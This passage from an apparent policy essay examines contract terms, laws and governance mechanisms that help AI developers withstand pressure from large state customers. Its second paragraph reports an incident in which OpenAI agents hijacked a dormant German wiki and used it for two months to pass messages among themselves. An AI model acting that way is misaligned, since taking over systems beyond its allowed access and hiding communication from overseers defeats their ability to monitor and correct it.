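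The risk that staff will report violations may be a bigger deterrent than fines. California and Illinois forbid developers from signing contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. The wording seems broad enough to cover a secrecy clause in a customer's contract. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York left such protections out of its law. The European Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). These measures would not stop the foreign state from prosecuting an employee who lived there.

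All of these duties depend on somebody noticing the incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the wiki, and OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The researchers could find the wiki because it was on the public internet, but outsiders would have little chance of finding a break-in on a ministry's private servers.

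### Use policies and the right to suspend service

A contract can provide that the developer's use policy prevails if it conflicts with the contract's other terms. Microsoft's standard terms already barred mass surveillance when journalists reported on Unit 8200, so the company could act without renegotiating. A determined buyer would ask for its own version of the policy, or ask the developer to freeze the policy as of the day of signing. It might also rename a forbidden use, for example by calling a list of likely protesters a "public order forecast". Precise definitions help against renaming, but only if the developer can see how the buyer uses the model. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits Anthropic had set.

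A large developer could use the state laws to make some of its rules harder to waive in private. It must follow its own published framework, so it could write into the framework that no customer receives the weights. Giving a ministry a copy would then break the law unless the developer changed the rule, and it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This would work for weights because the framework has to cover their security, but it would do little for the photograph filter.

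A use policy has little practical value unless the developer has the right to suspend service. Microsoft kept that right, while Google and Amazon reportedly gave it up in the Nimbus contract. A buyer that can't remove the right may ask for a long notice period, heavy damages for a mistaken suspension, or a copy of the weights "for continuity". The copy is the most serious demand, because the buyer could then keep running the model without the developer.

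### Prepayment and a cap on one buyer

Prepayment reduces what a developer loses by refusing a state's demand. In the earlier hold-up example, a developer spent $60 million adapting a model for one state and then stood to lose $90 million by refusing. If the state had paid $60 million in advance and couldn't reclaim it, the developer would lose $30 million by refusing and would still have covered its costs.

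Cerebras's customer deposits show that large advance payments are realistic in this industry, but how well they protect a developer depends on the refund terms. A buyer could insist on a right to a refund if the developer suspends service for any reason, and a developer that had already spent the money would then be more dependent than before. The buyer can also wait until the contract is due for renewal and use that as leverage.

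Minimum purchase commitments spread the same protection over several years, because the state must pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. They protect the developer only if it can collect what it is owed. It would help if the state agreed to arbitrate abroad, as G42 reportedly did with Microsoft. It would also help if the state waived its immunity in writing, including its immunity from having assets seized.

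The most direct way to limit dependence is to cap the share of revenue that can come from one buyer. Banking has a close parallel in international standards that generally limit a bank's exposure to one borrower to 25% of its core capital. The standards count borrowers as one if they are under common control or likely to fail together, but they exempt lending to governments. A cap for an AI developer would need to include governments, and to count each one together with the companies, universities and funds it controls. Otherwise the state could divide its orders among them to avoid the cap.

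A strict cap on one customer's share of revenue would be very expensive for a young company. In 2025, Cerebras earned about $71 million from customers outside Abu Dhabi. A 30% cap would have limited its revenue from Abu Dhabi to about $31 million instead of roughly $439 million, reducing its total revenue by 80%. Cerebras might have struggled to grow large enough to win OpenAI's business. A cap that tightened over several years would be more realistic, as would a rule that the company keep enough cash to survive 18 months without its largest customer.

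### Approval by people who don't need the revenue

A developer could require its board, or an outside body, to approve any large contract with a foreign state and any later exception to its safety policy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version for all important AI decisions. A named person would own each decision, an outside supervisor would have the power to stop it, and the developer would publish a summary. A government could classify the contents of a record, but not the fact that it existed. The proposal draws on fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. These precedents make the idea plausible but don't show that it would work against a foreign state.

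*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that a government authorises. In return, developers certified by these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball doesn't propose that the bodies approve state contracts, but a certifier could make such approval a condition of certification. A developer that signed a state contract without approval would then risk losing its legal protection, which could cost it far more than $1 million. However, protection from these lawsuits also gives a developer less reason to watch what a ministry does with its model.

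Whoever gives approval has to be independent of the customer's money. The EU code's definition of an independent outsider is a good starting point because it excludes anyone with financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An ordinary board may fail that test, because its members answer to shareholders who want the revenue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer, but its role is to elect directors, not to review contracts. Even an independent reviewer can give way under pressure, as the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office did. A buyer could also avoid review by splitting an order into small contracts or by insisting that only people with its security clearance see the details.

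### Publishing requests and refusals

Technology companies already publish some of the requests they receive from governments. Google has reported government requests to remove content since 2010. An AI developer could publish similar figures on requests to change a model, relax a safety rule or withhold information, and on how many it granted. Staff and other customers would then notice if the developer began granting more of them. The developer could also tell a ministry that any exception made for it would appear in the next report.

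Totals of granted and refused requests can mislead, because a developer that refused nine trivial requests and granted one dangerous one would appear firm. The developer should therefore also describe the type of each request. But if it has only one large state customer, even a vague description may identify the ministry involved. The ministry could also forbid publication or make its requests orally. The totals would omit changes that a developer makes because it expects a request, such as removing a filter. Regular tests of the model could detect some of those changes.

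### What the protections cost

Each of these terms will lose the developer some sales. Whether the public benefits depends on who makes those sales instead. The Pentagon and Unit 8200 both had another supplier available. If a less careful supplier offers an equally good model, refusing costs the first developer money and may barely delay the use it objected to. But a replacement supplier may keep some of the first developer's limits, as OpenAI says it did.

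Laws that bind every supplier reduce this problem, since a ministry gains nothing by switching to a competitor with the same duties. California's duties also apply to foreign companies, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no business in the United States. Wealthy buyers have alternatives, and Saudi Arabia has already turned to a Chinese company for an Arabic model.

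States also have a fair claim to reliable service. A government that runs hospitals on a foreign model can't let a company's executives switch it off over a disputed reading of a use policy. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable in June 2026, though the US government ordered it, showed how suddenly a foreign customer can lose access. A contract could let the developer stop a forbidden use immediately but require it to give 90 days' notice and help move data before ending any service a hospital needs. An arbitrator could rule on disputed suspensions within days. Ministries that care mainly about reliability should find most of this acceptable, though some will object on principle to a foreign company judging how they govern.
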